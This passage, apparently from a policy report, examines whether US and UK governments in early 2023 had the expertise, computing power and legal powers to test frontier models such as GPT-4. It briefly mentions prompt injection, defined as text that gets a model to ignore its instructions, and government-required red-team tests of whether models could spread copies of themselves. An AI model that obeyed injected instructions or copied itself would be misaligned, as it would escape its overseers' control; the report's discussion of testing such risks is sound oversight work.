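The training governments offered was much more basic. British officials aimed to give more than 6,500 non-specialist senior civil servants some grounding in digital technology, but only about 200 had received it by early 2023, according to the National Audit Office. The number of digital apprentices fell from 800 to 637 between October 2021 and December 2022. In the US, Trump had ordered the Office of Personnel Management to work out how temporary moves between agencies could spread AI expertise, but it finished that work years late.

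Borrowing people was faster than hiring them. Yarin Gal became the UK taskforce's research director while remaining an associate professor at Oxford. Two founders of the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, joined on secondment to develop tests of social harms. By the end of October 2023 the taskforce had 11 partner organisations. American agencies could borrow staff from universities and some non-profits under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, and the Office of Personnel Management later found that some agencies were using it to recruit for AI work. The act does not cover ordinary companies, so an agency could not have used it to borrow an engineer from OpenAI.

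A borrowed team might have run a single test as well as a permanent one, but an official still had to decide what to test, choose the team and judge whether its results were sound. Lawrence and colleagues cite several earlier studies which argue that agencies need AI experts on staff for similar reasons. At DSIT in June 2023, these decisions would probably have fallen to the department's only frontier AI researcher.

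## How did government computing power compare with the developers' clusters?

The US government owned a supercomputer, Frontier, with nearly twice the theoretical speed of the cluster OpenAI reportedly used to train GPT-4. The three systems available to British researchers had a combined speed of about a twenty-fifth of that cluster's. This gap mattered much less for testing a frontier model than for training one, because a finished model the size of GPT-3 fits on a single server.

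### What British researchers had

The best British figures come from the UK government's *Independent Review of The Future of Compute*, which an outside panel published on 6 March 2023. Its chair, Zoubin Ghahramani, was a Cambridge professor and a vice president of research at Google. The panel put the UK's share of global computing capacity at 1.3 per cent in November 2022. The country's fastest public machine, ARCHER2, ranked 28th in the world, down six places in a year.

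Both figures come from the Top500, a list that ranks supercomputers by how fast they solve equations using 64-bit numbers. That precision suits weather forecasts and jet engine simulations, but language models work well with 16-bit numbers, and developers train them on accelerators, chips that do huge numbers of these less precise calculations at once. ARCHER2 had only ordinary processors, so its rank is a poor guide to its usefulness for AI. Entry is also voluntary, and *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) points out that cloud companies have little reason to interrupt profitable work to run the test. The UK's share of the world's AI computing was therefore probably below 1.3 per cent.

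The panel's count of accelerators is more useful. Researchers had 984 Nvidia A100s: 456 in the Tursa system, 320 in Wilkes3 and 208 in Baskerville. A fourth system, JADE, had 504 older V100s. The panel wanted the government to provide at least 3,000 new top-grade accelerators by summer 2023.

French researchers had trained BLOOM, an open language model, on 384 A100s in four months. Tursa had more chips, so Britain could in principle have trained a similar model if everyone else had stopped using Tursa for three or four months. But DiRAC, the organisation that ran Tursa, reported that its systems were 120 per cent oversubscribed, and the Cambridge service that included Wilkes3 had already allocated its time six months ahead. When researchers at Imperial College London and DeepMind needed 850,000 chip-hours for a chemistry project in 2020, they used a German supercomputer. That many chip-hours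 would have occupied all 984 British A100s for five weeks.

The panel counted only chips available to researchers, so its total excludes any that GCHQ had. The Met Office and the Atomic Weapons Establishment ran their own large computers, which were mostly or entirely closed to other users. The review doesn't give the number of accelerators at either organisation.

### Comparing the clusters on paper

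A cluster's peak speed is the number of chips multiplied by the most calculations each chip can do in a second. For 16-bit numbers, an A100 can do up to 312 trillion calculations a second and a V100 up to 125 trillion. An exaflop is a million trillion calculations a second.

The US Energy Department's Oak Ridge National Laboratory had two very large machines. Summit, which opened to users in 2018, had 27,648 V100s. Frontier had 9,408 nodes, or individual computers, each with four AMD MI250X accelerators (Holmen, 2024, *Frontier Exascale Architecture*). AMD gives the peak speed of each of these 37,632 accelerators as 383 trillion calculations a second. The department also had Perlmutter, with about 6,000 A100s.

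| Chips | Number and type | Peak 16-bit speed (exaflops) |
|---|---|---|
| UK researchers' A100s | 984 A100s | 0.31 |
| What the UK panel requested | 3,000, if A100s | 0.94 |
| Perlmutter | 6,000 A100s | 1.9 |
| Summit | 27,648 V100s | 3.5 |
| GPT-4 cluster, 2024 estimate | 20,000 A100s | 6.2 |
| Meta's A100s in 2022 | 21,400 A100s | 6.7 |
| GPT-4 cluster, 2023 estimate | 25,000 A100s | 7.8 |
| Frontier | 37,632 MI250Xs | 14.4 |

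Meta's chips were spread across more than one place, with some on Microsoft's cloud. The table omits Anthropic, Google and DeepMind because there is no comparable count for them. Google trained its models on chips it designed itself and published little about how many it had.

Pilz and colleagues also list Frontier as the fastest known AI supercomputer in June 2023, at 14.4 exaflops. Their table gives Summit 3.46 exaflops, but a footnote gives it 35. The footnote must be wrong, because Summit's 27,648 chips, at 125 trillion calculations a second each, cannot exceed 3.46 exaflops. The text above the footnote also describes Colossus, a cluster that xAI was running in 2025, as over 50 times faster than Summit. Colossus had a speed of about 200 exaflops, so that is true only of the lower figure. Summit, which dates from 2018, had less than half the speed of the GPT-4 cluster, but the footnote's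 figure would make it more than four times as fast.

### How good is the figure for GPT-4?

OpenAI has not published the size of the cluster. The figure of 25,000 A100s comes from *GPT-4 Architecture, Infrastructure, Training Dataset, Costs, Vision, MoE* (Patel and Wong, 2023), published in July 2023 by SemiAnalysis, a newsletter about the chip industry. Patel and Wong wrote that they had gathered information from "many sources", whom they did not name. The hardware details were for paying subscribers, but they spread quickly through reposts such as Metaverse Imagen's *GPT-4 Tokens* and a summary by Longport (2023). These are copies of one report, so they don't corroborate it.

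A year later, *100,000 H100 Clusters* (Patel and Nishball, 2024), from the same newsletter, reported fewer chips, about 20,000 A100s used by OpenAI for 90 to 100 days. It kept the earlier estimate of the total work, about 21.5 million exaflop-seconds (an exaflop-second is what a one-exaflop machine does in a second at full speed). Over 95 days, 25,000 chips would do that much work at 34 per cent of their peak speed, in line with the 32 to 36 per cent in the reposts, while 20,000 chips would need to run at 42 per cent. Both rates are plausible, since SemiAnalysis' *The AI Brick Wall* puts the practical limit for A100s at about 60 per cent.

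With either number, Frontier's theoretical speed was about twice the cluster's, and the UK's A100s had 4 or 5 per cent of the cluster's speed. At the rate per chip that OpenAI reportedly achieved, those 984 A100s would have taken more than six years to train GPT-4.

### Why peak speed misleads

No cluster runs at its peak speed for long. A model like GPT-4 is too big for one chip, so engineers split it across many. According to the reposted account, OpenAI split each layer's calculations among eight chips and divided the layers into 15 groups, so 120 chips held one copy of the model. Many copies processed different parts of the training data at the same time and then combined their results. Chips therefore spend part of their time waiting for data from other chips. If one fails, the engineers may have to restart from the last saved version. According to the reposts, failures were part of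 the reason OpenAI's chips worked at a low rate.

Frontier would have matched the 25,000 A100s even at 18 per cent of its peak. Summit would have needed 76 per cent of its peak, which is unrealistic.

Software was probably Frontier's biggest handicap. Most AI developers wrote programs for Nvidia's chips, but Frontier used AMD's. Pilz and colleagues cite an assessment that a later AMD chip was less useful than Nvidia's H100 for large-scale training, despite its higher peak speed. Engineers could adapt a model to run on Frontier, but this took time and skill. Summit had Nvidia chips, but each had only 16 gigabytes of memory (Papatheodore 2022, *Crusher Tips & Tricks*), so programmers would have had to divide a large model among many more of them.

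The network was probably less of a problem at Oak Ridge, because large scientific simulations also need processors to exchange results constantly. It was a bigger problem for Britain, because Tursa, Wilkes3 and Baskerville were separate systems and nobody could have used their 984 chips as one cluster. The largest available cluster, Tursa, had a peak of 0.14 exaflops.

OpenAI could also use its cluster for one model at a time, while many users shared the public machines. Frontier was due to enter full operation on 1 January 2023, according to Quality Digest, with researchers from the INCITE programme. Scientists, including British ones, apply to INCITE for time on the Energy Department's computers to study subjects such as new drugs and materials. To train a rival to GPT-4, the department would have had to take most of Frontier away from these researchers for weeks or months. Testing a model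 would have needed so few nodes that other users might hardly have noticed.

### The shift to private ownership

It was becoming unusual for a government to own the fastest known AI computer. Pilz and colleagues collected data on about 500 AI supercomputers that existed or were planned between 2019 and 2025, along with some older ones. They included only systems at least 1 per cent as fast as the leader at the time. Between 2019 and 2025, companies' share of the total computing power rose from less than 40 per cent to about 80 per cent, while the share owned by governments and universities fell from about 60 per cent to 15 per cent.

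The best company systems became 2.7 times faster each year and the best public ones 1.9 times faster, so the ratio of company to public performance grew by about 40 per cent a year. Frontier, a public supercomputer, cost about $600 million, which a government could justify as spending on a scientific instrument. xAI's Colossus cost an estimated $7 billion, which the company could hope to recover from customers.

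The study covers only 10 to 20 per cent of the world's AI computing power, including less than 4 per cent of Google's own chips and none of Apple's AI supercomputers. It is therefore weak evidence that Frontier was the fastest in June 2023, because Google could have had a faster system that it never announced. The finding that ownership shifted towards companies is more reliable. Governments usually publish details of their supercomputers and companies often don't, so the missing systems are mostly private. Adding them would raise the companies' share, though companies may already have been ahead in 2019.

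Organizations can use chips they don't own by renting them from cloud companies. Pilz and colleagues note that renting more than a few thousand chips, even briefly, can be too expensive for academics. A government would need far fewer to test a model.

### Plans for more computing power

Both governments received plans for new research computers in early 2023. In the US, the NAIRR Task Force's *Strengthening and Democratizing the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Innovation Ecosystem* (2023) proposed a National AI Research Resource costing $2.6 billion over six years. Of that, $2.25 billion would pay for computers, data and other resources in three rounds of $750 million, each somewhat more than the cost of Frontier. An organisation to run it would cost another $55 million to $65 million a year.

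Congress ordered the task force in a 2020 law. It began in June 2021 and did most of its work before ChatGPT was released. It wanted to help people who lacked the computers of large technology companies, chiefly researchers and students at universities, non-profits and small businesses. It said research on AI testing, auditing and safety would benefit, and proposed a secure zone for sensitive data. The proposed resource could have trained people to evaluate models and paid for better methods. But it would not have given NIST its own cluster, and in January 2023 Congress still had to take the first step of funding it.

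The 3,000 accelerators that the British panel proposed were also meant for researchers and companies, as part of an AI Research Resource. The panel knew that buying a large computer would take time and suggested renting from cloud companies until it was ready. In the meantime, DiRAC was due to add 256 A100s to Tursa during 2023.

One possible use for the new machines was the Turing Foundation Model, a large language model that the Alan Turing Institute hoped to build with the government and private companies. The UK government's review describes it as a "sovereign" resource that the public sector could trust, and as a way to train hundreds of PhD students. Those students might have become good evaluators, because someone who has trained a large model knows where its abilities come from and how to bring them out. But officials would have learned little about GPT-4 from the model itself, and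 building it would have taken chips and engineers that a testing team also needed.

The review reports a much larger proposal from Anthropic, which suggested that the US public sector would need around 100,000 top-grade accelerators to compete with private laboratories. If those were A100s, together they would have been four times as fast as the cluster reportedly used for GPT-4. A government would need that many only if it planned to develop frontier models itself.

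### How much a test needs

To run a model, an evaluator needs enough memory to hold its weights. GPT-3's 175 billion weights fill 350 gigabytes at two bytes each. A server with eight 80-gigabyte A100s has 640 gigabytes, which leaves room for the text the model is working on. Some A100s had only 40 gigabytes, and GPT-3 would need two eight-GPU servers of that kind.

Frontier could do the same with one node. Each of a node's four accelerators appears to software as two chips with 64 gigabytes of memory each, for a total of 512 gigabytes, according to *Frontier System Architecture* (2023) by OLCF, the Oak Ridge facility that runs Frontier. Summit would have needed at least 22 of its V100s.

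Speed is rarely a problem for evaluators. To produce each token for a single user, a chip has to read all the weights it holds from memory. A Frontier node can read 12.8 trillion bytes a second, so it could generate at most about 36 tokens a second for one user from this model. That is faster than most people read, and an evaluator can get more tokens per second in total by processing many questions together.

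A model does roughly two calculations per weight for each token. At 500 tokens a question, the whole MMLU benchmark would take about 2.5 quintillion calculations. A server with eight A100s could finish in about 50 minutes at a third of its peak speed. Training GPT-4 reportedly took almost nine million times as much computing. Some tests, such as very large public benchmark runs on dozens of models, need much more computing than MMLU, but still only a tiny fraction of what it takes to train a frontier model.

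GPT-4 was probably much bigger than GPT-3. Patel and Nishball estimated that it had 1.8 trillion parameters, which would fill 3.6 terabytes. Holding them would take six servers with eight 80-gigabyte A100s each, or eight of Frontier's 9,408 nodes. At about $1 an hour for each A100, the price assumed in the reposted account, the six servers would cost around $1,150 a day. A small customer might have paid several times as much, but the UK taskforce, with £100 million, could still have afforded that easily.

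Fine-tuning takes more memory than running a model, because the computer has to store information about how to adjust each weight as well as the weight itself. Patel and Nishball estimate 10.8 terabytes for GPT-4, or six bytes per parameter. At that rate, the 175-billion-parameter model would need about one terabyte, three times what it takes to run. Common training methods use up to 16 bytes per parameter, or 2.8 terabytes for this model, which would still take only five servers. Some methods use less memory because they leave the original weights alone and train a small set of additional ones, so they need little more than running the model does.

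Britain's chip shortage would have started to cause problems with full fine-tuning of GPT-4. That would have taken at least 135 of the larger-memory A100s, about a seventh of the UK's total, or more of the versions with less memory. Officials would have had to rent the chips or persuade the operators of a research system to postpone other people's work. On Frontier, the same job would have needed 22 nodes at the lower estimate.

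### Was compute or access the bigger obstacle?

For most tests of a frontier model in early 2023, access was a bigger obstacle than computing power. A government needed almost no hardware to test a model through an API. If it had a copy of the weights, the US had far more hardware than it needed, and the UK could have borrowed or rented enough. Without API access or the weights, the US could not have used the 37,632 accelerators in its Frontier supercomputer to find out what GPT-4 could do.

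*Response to the UK's Future of Compute Review*, by Whittlestone, Avin and colleagues, made a similar point soon after the review came out. It said that one reason to give academics more computing power was to let them scrutinise frontier models, but that access to models the companies had already trained might achieve this more directly. It called for the proposed AI Research Resource to offer API access to frontier models as well as chips. Girish Sastry, one of the five who wrote it, worked at OpenAI, which might have preferred giving researchers an API to having them build competing models. The argument is still sound, because a university that trained its own weaker model would not be studying the frontier models.

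The panel had suggested that public computers could host companies' models and share them securely with selected users. That would have suited a government that wanted to keep its test questions secret. But the computer would have had to be secure enough for developers to trust it with their models' weights, so a university system with thousands of users was a poor candidate, however many chips it had.

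Compute was a more serious limit on research into better tests. To check whether a test can detect a hidden ability, for example, researchers might train several models that have the ability and several that don't, then repeat the experiment with models of different sizes. Studying a model's internal calculations can also take many runs. The developers could do this work on their own clusters, while British academics had to compete for time on Tursa. Compute limited American government scientists less, although they too needed somebody to approve the time and adapt the software.

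Running LLaMA required only two of the larger A100s, so a British team could have run the leaked copy in March 2023 on hardware the country already had.

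## Could either government compel a developer to hand over a model?

In early 2023 both governments could compel a developer to hand over documents about a model, including the results of the developer's own safety tests. Neither had a law that clearly let it demand the model itself. The US Defense Production Act came closest, because its wording is broad enough to support an argument for access, but no court had considered whether it could be used that way.

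### Documents and working models

Compulsory process is a legal demand that the recipient must answer, such as a subpoena. Most powers of this kind are for obtaining records. If officials had wanted to know whether GPT-4 could help a novice break into a network, they could have demanded the reports of OpenAI's red-teamers, but they would have learned nothing about attacks that the red-teamers had not tried.

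With access to a working model, officials could have tried such attacks themselves, either through an API account, preferably with the model's usual refusals turned off, or with a copy of the weights. Otherwise, the developer could have run the government's test and reported the result. An order for the weights would also have had to cover the software that runs the model, and probably some help from the developer's engineers. A company can comply with a demand for documents by sending copies, but providing access to a model takes weeks of cooperation, which an unwilling company can make difficult without openly refusing.

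### The main American powers

| Power | Trigger | What the government could demand | Could that include a model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civil investigative demand (FTC Act, section 20) | Reason to believe someone holds material relevant to an unfair or deceptive practice or an antitrust violation | Documents, "tangible things", written answers, testimony | Weights arguably; API access and new tests probably not |
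| Special report (FTC Act, section 6(b)) | An FTC study or inquiry, with no suspected violation | Written reports and answers | No |
| Information power (Defense Production Act, section 705) | A need for information to carry out the Act, including studies of industry | Information, reports, testimony, inspection of records, premises and property | Arguably, through inspection |
| Priorities and allocations (Defense Production Act, section 101) | A national defence need | Priority for government orders, and possibly forced contracts | API access probably; weights doubtful |
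| Foreign investment review (Defense Production Act, section 721) | A foreign investor gaining control of a US business, or certain smaller stakes | Information about the deal, and conditions on approval | Only as a condition of the deal |
| Export controls (Export Control Reform Act 2018) | Export of a controlled item | Records and licence applications | Not directly |
| Federal contract terms (procurement law) | A company wants the contract | Whatever the contract provides | Yes, if the company agrees |

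The FTC had the most practice at questioning technology companies. The U.S. Code requires the FTC's civil investigative demands to name the conduct under investigation and the law that conduct may have broken. The company answers under oath. It normally has up to 20 days to ask the FTC to change or withdraw the demand, and if it refuses to comply, the FTC has to ask a federal court to enforce the demand.

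It is unclear whether the FTC could have used such a demand to get a model's weights. The statute defines documents as books, records, reports and the like, but does not define "tangible things". The FTC's procedural rules cover data stored in any electronic medium, and weights are data. But a developer would have had a good argument that an agency investigating misleading advertisements can find out what it needs without taking the company's most valuable trade secret. API access fits the wording less well than weights do, because it is a continuing service. A new test is also a poor fit, because a company answering written questions has to certify that it has supplied the information it has or knows, which does not include the results of a test that has not been run.

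The FTC could of course have bought a ChatGPT subscription like anyone else. It needed legal powers only for what OpenAI did not sell.

Section 6(b) was probably the better tool for finding out how developers tested their models. According to the FTC's summary of its powers (2025), it can use these orders for wide-ranging studies with no law enforcement purpose, and can publish parts of what it learns. It could have sent OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepMind the same questions and compared their answers, but it would have received only descriptions of tests. In a later order to companies offering AI chatbots, the FTC required a sworn report that an official had prepared from books, records and correspondence. In January 2024, the FTC sent section 6(b) orders to OpenAI and Anthropic to study their partnerships with larger technology companies.

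The FTC would also have had trouble sharing the answers with people who could use them. The U.S. Code lets it give a company's confidential commercial information to other federal law enforcement agencies if they promise to use it only for law enforcement. NIST is not a law enforcement agency, so its AI staff probably could not have used the FTC's files to design a test for GPT-4.

### The FTC's demand to OpenAI

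On 13 July 2023 the Washington Post published a redacted copy of a civil investigative demand that the FTC had sent to OpenAI. In it, the FTC asked 49 questions and requested 17 classes of documents (*The FTC's Investigation of OpenAI*, by the law firm Mintz, 2023). The FTC wanted to know whether OpenAI had mishandled personal data or harmed people through its models' false statements about them.

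The FTC asked OpenAI how it assessed the safety of its products before launch, how it retrained and refined its models, and what it had done to test whether they would make false or disparaging statements about real people. *Leaked FTC Civil Investigative Demand to OpenAI*, a note by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, reports that the FTC also asked about the testing and auditing of plugins, which connect ChatGPT to other services. It asked for details of any "prompt injection" attacks, in which someone writes text that gets a model to ignore its instructions.

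The FTC also asked for complaints about "safety challenges", a term OpenAI had used in its report on GPT-4 for problems that included cyberattacks and the spread of weapons. OpenAI's answers could therefore have included reports of dangerous misuse, even though the investigation was about consumer protection.

The FTC also asked about OpenAI's business. It wanted a detailed account of the data used for each large language model since mid-2020, according to CIO Dive. It asked which outside organisations had access to the models and whether they paid for it, as The National's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman disappointed by leak disclosing FTC's ChatGPT probe* (2023) reports. The FTC might have learned from the answer who outside OpenAI could test GPT-4.

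The two law firms go through the demand topic by topic, and neither mentions a request for weights, for a version of a model without safeguards, or for OpenAI to run tests that the FTC had designed. The FTC was asking what OpenAI already knew, which may have been enough for a consumer protection case. The FTC would have got the results if OpenAI had measured how often ChatGPT made false claims about people, and if OpenAI had never checked, that might have helped the FTC argue that the company had been careless.

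Senator Ted Cruz, the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, complained that the FTC was relying on legal theories that went beyond its authority, according to the committee's *Sen. Cruz Seeks Answers on FTC's Lawless Attempt at Regulating AI*. This was a weak objection to a request for documents, because the FTC can investigate before proving that anyone broke the law. The objection would have been much stronger if the FTC had demanded GPT-4's weights to see whether the model could help with weapons, because that question has little to do with deceiving consumers.

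The FTC's powers over models were stronger at the end of a case. Mintz notes that the agency had pioneered "algorithmic disgorgement", making companies delete algorithms they had built with improperly obtained data. But it had no established practice of obtaining and testing models. In November 2023 the FTC voted 3–0 to simplify the issuing of civil investigative demands in AI cases for the next ten years, which made the process faster without widening what it could demand.

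### The Defense Production Act

Section 705 of the Defense Production Act lets the US president obtain information from "any person" when this is necessary or appropriate for carrying out the Act, which Congress passed in 1950 to make sure that industry could supply the country's defence. Since 2003, the section has expressly covered studies of whether American industry can support national defence. Anyone who wilfully refuses to comply faces a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. For OpenAI's executives, the prison sentence would have been a much stronger deterrent than the fine.

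The US government could have used this power in early 2023 without a new law or a national emergency. A 2012 executive order had already delegated it to the Commerce Department, whose Bureau of Industry and Security regularly surveyed industries about topics such as employment, supply chains and research. The bureau would have had to define the purpose of a survey and confirm that no other agency had adequate data. Since no agency seems to have had much data on how developers tested frontier models, the bureau could probably have met both conditions within weeks.

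Section 705 also allows the government to inspect a person's "premises or property". A model is property, and an engineer cannot learn much about one without running it, so a government lawyer could have argued that inspection includes testing. A developer's lawyer could have replied that Congress was thinking of factories and warehouses, and that inspecting something does not normally mean taking away a copy. The government's argument is plausible for a test on the developer's own machines but much weaker for a demand to hand over the weights.

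Section 101 of the Defense Production Act covers supplying the government, not giving it information. In February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the Act against Anthropic, which would not let the Pentagon use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. Law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2026) then analysed the section in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, explaining that the government has a well-established right to have its orders for an existing product filled before other customers' orders. In March 2023, when GPT-4's API had a waiting list, a defence agency could probably have used this right to get access first.

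It is less clear whether the US government can force a company to accept a contract for something it does not normally sell. Some federal agencies think it can, but Rozenshtein cites James Baker, a former military appeals judge, who finds no clear support for this in the statute's text. Under the Commerce Department's regulations, a company can normally reject an order for an item it does not supply. OpenAI did not sell GPT-4's weights or a version of the model without refusals. The government might have answered that such a version already existed, because OpenAI had trained the model before teaching it to refuse. That argument would have been stronger than one for making OpenAI retrain the finished model, which Rozenshtein thinks looks much more like a demand for a new product.

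### The October 2023 executive order

On 30 October 2023 President Biden used the Act's information power in Executive Order 14110. The order gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring reports from companies that were developing, or intended to develop, very capable models (Federal Register, 2023). The companies had to describe their training plans, who held the model weights and how they protected those weights. They also had to report the results of red-teaming, including any tests of whether a model made it easier to build biological weapons, find and exploit software flaws, or spread copies of itself.

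The order did not require companies to let the government use a model, and its initial reporting thresholds were high. The reporting rules covered a general-purpose model only if training it took more than 100 trillion trillion calculations, nearly five times SemiAnalysis's estimate for GPT-4. Companies also had to report any computing cluster with a theoretical speed of at least 100 exaflops, while estimates for the GPT-4 cluster were between 6 and 8 exaflops. If the same thresholds had applied in early 2023, OpenAI would probably have had nothing to report about GPT-4, though it might have had to disclose plans for a successor.

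The department sent a mandatory survey to developers on 26 January 2024, 88 days after the order. In September it proposed a permanent system in the Federal Register (2024). A company with a model or cluster above the threshold would notify the department every quarter, then have 30 days to answer detailed questions. The department estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds at the time, and that together they would spend about 5,000 hours a year on the reports.

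### Did the order stretch the law?

AllSides' *Conservatives prepare attack on Biden's AI order* (2024) reports that technology lobbyists and Republican lawmakers attacked the order before its first deadlines. They objected to Biden's use of what they considered emergency powers to make companies disclose private projects. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre, pointed out that Biden had based the reporting rules on a Cold War defence law, although concerns about discrimination and lost jobs had partly motivated the order. The National Taxpayers Union's *Recent Defense Production Act Use on AI & Drug Manufacturing* called the reporting rules an overreach.

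The Commerce Department argued in its defence that military suppliers were starting to build AI into equipment, intelligence systems and cybersecurity software, so the government needed to know which American companies could make advanced models and whether those models were reliable and secure against attack. It said the government also had to prepare the defence industry for enemies who might use the models to develop weapons. The Act's definition of national defence includes homeland security and help for critical infrastructure, so the department did not have to limit itself to weapons factories.

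The department had the better argument on surveys, because Congress had expressly authorised studies of industry, and who is building a technology with military uses is an ordinary subject for one. The Mercatus Center's point about discrimination and jobs applies better to the order as a whole than to the reporting rules, which were mainly about security. The critics had a stronger case against the quarterly reports. A permanent duty to tell the government about safety tests looks more like regulation than a study, and Congress had passed no law to regulate frontier models. American courts have become sceptical when the executive branch claims sweeping new powers under old or ambiguous statutes. No court ruled on the order, so the question was not settled.

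The speed of the January 2024 survey is good evidence that the department could have asked developers about their tests in early 2023. The department already had the power it used, and the White House's standard approval for industrial surveys already covered this kind of work, but the president did not order it to act until October 2023. To run a survey in early 2023, the department would also have needed people who could write the questions and judge the answers.

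The order is weaker evidence that the government could have obtained a model. Rozenshtein argues that Biden's use of the Act makes it harder for a company to claim that the law does not apply to AI at all, but does not make every demand lawful. He also quotes Baker's observation that a power can give the government leverage even if it is never used. OpenAI might have agreed to a private test rather than argue in court about whether its model was "property". Such pressure works only if the company believes that officials are willing to use the law, and they gave little sign of that before October 2023.

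President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The department had not yet finalised its reporting rule. Trump had considered the requirement to submit safety tests too burdensome, CIO Dive reports, but in June 2026 he signed an order asking companies to voluntarily give the government 30 days' access to certain models before wider release. This order also prohibits requiring a licence or clearance before release, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). So even when the US government wanted to test models itself, it did not legally require companies to hand them over.

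### Investment, exports and contracts

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) reviews foreign investments in American companies for security risks. It can question the companies and approve a deal on conditions. *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* notes that CFIUS gets its authority from the Act but operates somewhat independently of the Act's other powers. If a foreign company had tried to buy Anthropic, CFIUS might have made access to the models a condition of approval, provided the access addressed a risk from the sale. It could not do this with the large investments of early 2023, Microsoft's in OpenAI and Google's in Anthropic, because both investors were American.

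Export controls were an even less direct route. The Commerce Department could require a licence before a company sent certain technology abroad, and could demand records to enforce the rules. In October 2022 it had restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, but in early 2023 it had no specific control on model weights. It issued one in January 2025 and dropped it four months later. With such a control, the department might have asked for test results before approving an export. But a company that kept its weights on American servers would not have needed a licence, and the department would have had no general right to examine its models.

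A federal contract could have given an agency much better access. Standard terms for buying commercial products let the government inspect or test what the supplier delivers, and an agency could have negotiated for more, such as a model without refusals or a copy on its own secure computers. But the company could turn down the contract, and a developer with plenty of private customers had little reason to accept intrusive terms for a small government order.

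### The main British powers

| Power | Trigger | What the government could demand | Could that include a model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CMA competition investigation (Competition Act 1998, section 26) | Reasonable grounds to suspect anti-competitive conduct | Documents and information | No clear right |
| CMA market study or investigation (Enterprise Act 2002, section 174) | A formal study or investigation | Documents, information and testimony | No clear right |
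| CMA consumer investigation (Consumer Rights Act 2015, Schedule 5) | A possible breach of consumer law | Documents and information; officers may also buy products | Ordinary paid access |
| Information notice (Data Protection Act 2018, section 142) | The Information Commissioner reasonably needs information | Written information | No |
| Assessment notice (Data Protection Act 2018, section 146) | A check on compliance with data protection law | Access to premises, documents and equipment; interviews | Possibly a supervised test involving personal data |
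| Investment review (National Security and Investment Act 2021) | A change of control that may threaten national security | Information, and conditions on the deal | Only as a condition of the deal |
| Warrants and notices (Investigatory Powers Act 2016) | National security or another listed purpose | Communications and other data; help from telecoms companies | Arguable, but not the law's purpose |

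The March 2023 AI white paper did not add to these powers. Roberts and colleagues note that the government expected to eventually give regulators a legal duty to consider its AI principles, but feared that acting too early would harm innovation.

The CMA could have made its review of foundation models a formal market study, which would have let it fine companies that ignored its requests, but those requests would still have been for documents and information. In 2024 Parliament passed the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act, which lets the CMA require the most powerful digital companies to perform a specified demonstration or test. The explicit wording suggests that the older laws did not clearly include this power.

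The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, had the British power closest to a right to test models. An assessment notice lets its staff enter a company's premises, examine equipment and watch the company process personal data. They might have watched an engineer enter real people's names to see whether a model revealed private details. A company that refused could have faced a fine of up to £17.5 million or 4 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever was higher. The ICO also had some relevant experience. Roberts and colleagues describe it as one of the most active regulators in this area, and it had published a guide to auditing AI. But it could use the notice only to check compliance with data protection law, not to test whether a model could help someone attack a power station.

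The National Security and Investment Act covers sales and licences of technology as well as takeovers of companies. In July 2022 ministers used it to stop the University of Manchester from licensing vision-sensing technology to a Chinese company. They can also examine an investment in a foreign company that supplies people in Britain, so the Act might have covered Microsoft's investment in OpenAI in January 2023. A general wish to know what GPT-4 could do was not enough, because ministers would have had to suspect that Microsoft's influence over OpenAI threatened British security. Any conditions they imposed would have had to address that threat.

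The Investigatory Powers Act governs surveillance and hacking by the police and intelligence agencies. An agency can interfere with equipment to obtain communications or "any other information" if a minister issues a warrant and a judge approves it. Read literally, this might include model weights on a server. But the agency would have had to show that hacking a company in an allied country was necessary and proportionate, which would have been very difficult when the government could ask for access instead. Ministers can also order telecoms operators in the UK to help with national security work, and a broad reading of "telecoms operator" might include a chatbot company. Recipients must keep these orders secret, so the absence of a public example does not prove that ministers never tried.

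### Could British law reach American companies?

Britain's powers over American companies were uncertain in early 2023. In 2021 the UK Supreme Court had ruled that fraud investigators could not make KBR, an American engineering company with no business in Britain, produce documents it held abroad. In February 2023 the Competition Appeal Tribunal used similar reasoning when it ruled that the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) could not compel BMW's German parent company to produce documents held outside the UK, even though BMW had a British subsidiary. The Court of Appeal reversed that decision about a year later. Until then, OpenAI could have cited the tribunal's ruling if the CMA had sent a demand to its San Francisco office in a competition case.

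Data protection law reached further, because it applies to foreign companies that offer services to people in Britain. But the ICO's best-known attempt to use it against an American AI company took years. In May 2022 the ICO fined Clearview AI, which sold face recognition to foreign police forces, more than £7.5 million. A tribunal overturned the fine in October 2023, ruling that the ICO had no jurisdiction, and a higher tribunal sided with the ICO in 2025. A government that wanted to test GPT-4 before its release could not have waited that long.

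A valid notice is also hard to enforce against a company with no British office to search and few British assets to seize. OpenAI did not announce its London office until 28 June 2023. The government could have threatened to restrict ChatGPT in Britain to secure a model for testing, but that would have fit poorly with ministers' aim for the country to lead in AI.

DeepMind was easier to reach because it was a British company headquartered in London, so officials could have served a notice there without any argument about jurisdiction. They would still have needed a suspected breach of competition law, a data protection question or a suitable investment as grounds, and none of those would have given them a general right to test DeepMind's models for dangerous capabilities.

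## What access did governments have by contract or agreement?

In early 2023, officials in both countries could use frontier models on much the same terms as any other customer. In June, three developers promised the UK special access, but nobody published the terms. No published account shows that officials of either government tested GPT-4 or Claude before its release.

| Route | Which models | Stage | Kind of access | Enforceable? |
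|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's standard API | Models on sale | After release | Prompts and replies | Yes, but OpenAI could end the contract at 30 days' notice |
| US DEF CON exercise, announced 4 May | Existing models from eight companies | Mostly after release | 50-minute public sessions in August | No |
| Microsoft's US government cloud, 7 June | GPT-4 and GPT-3 | After release | Prompts and replies | Yes, as a contract |
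| UK pledge, 12 June | Not stated | "Early or priority" | Not stated | No |
| US company commitments, 21 July | Future models | Before release | Tests by independent experts | Not directly |

### What a customer could do

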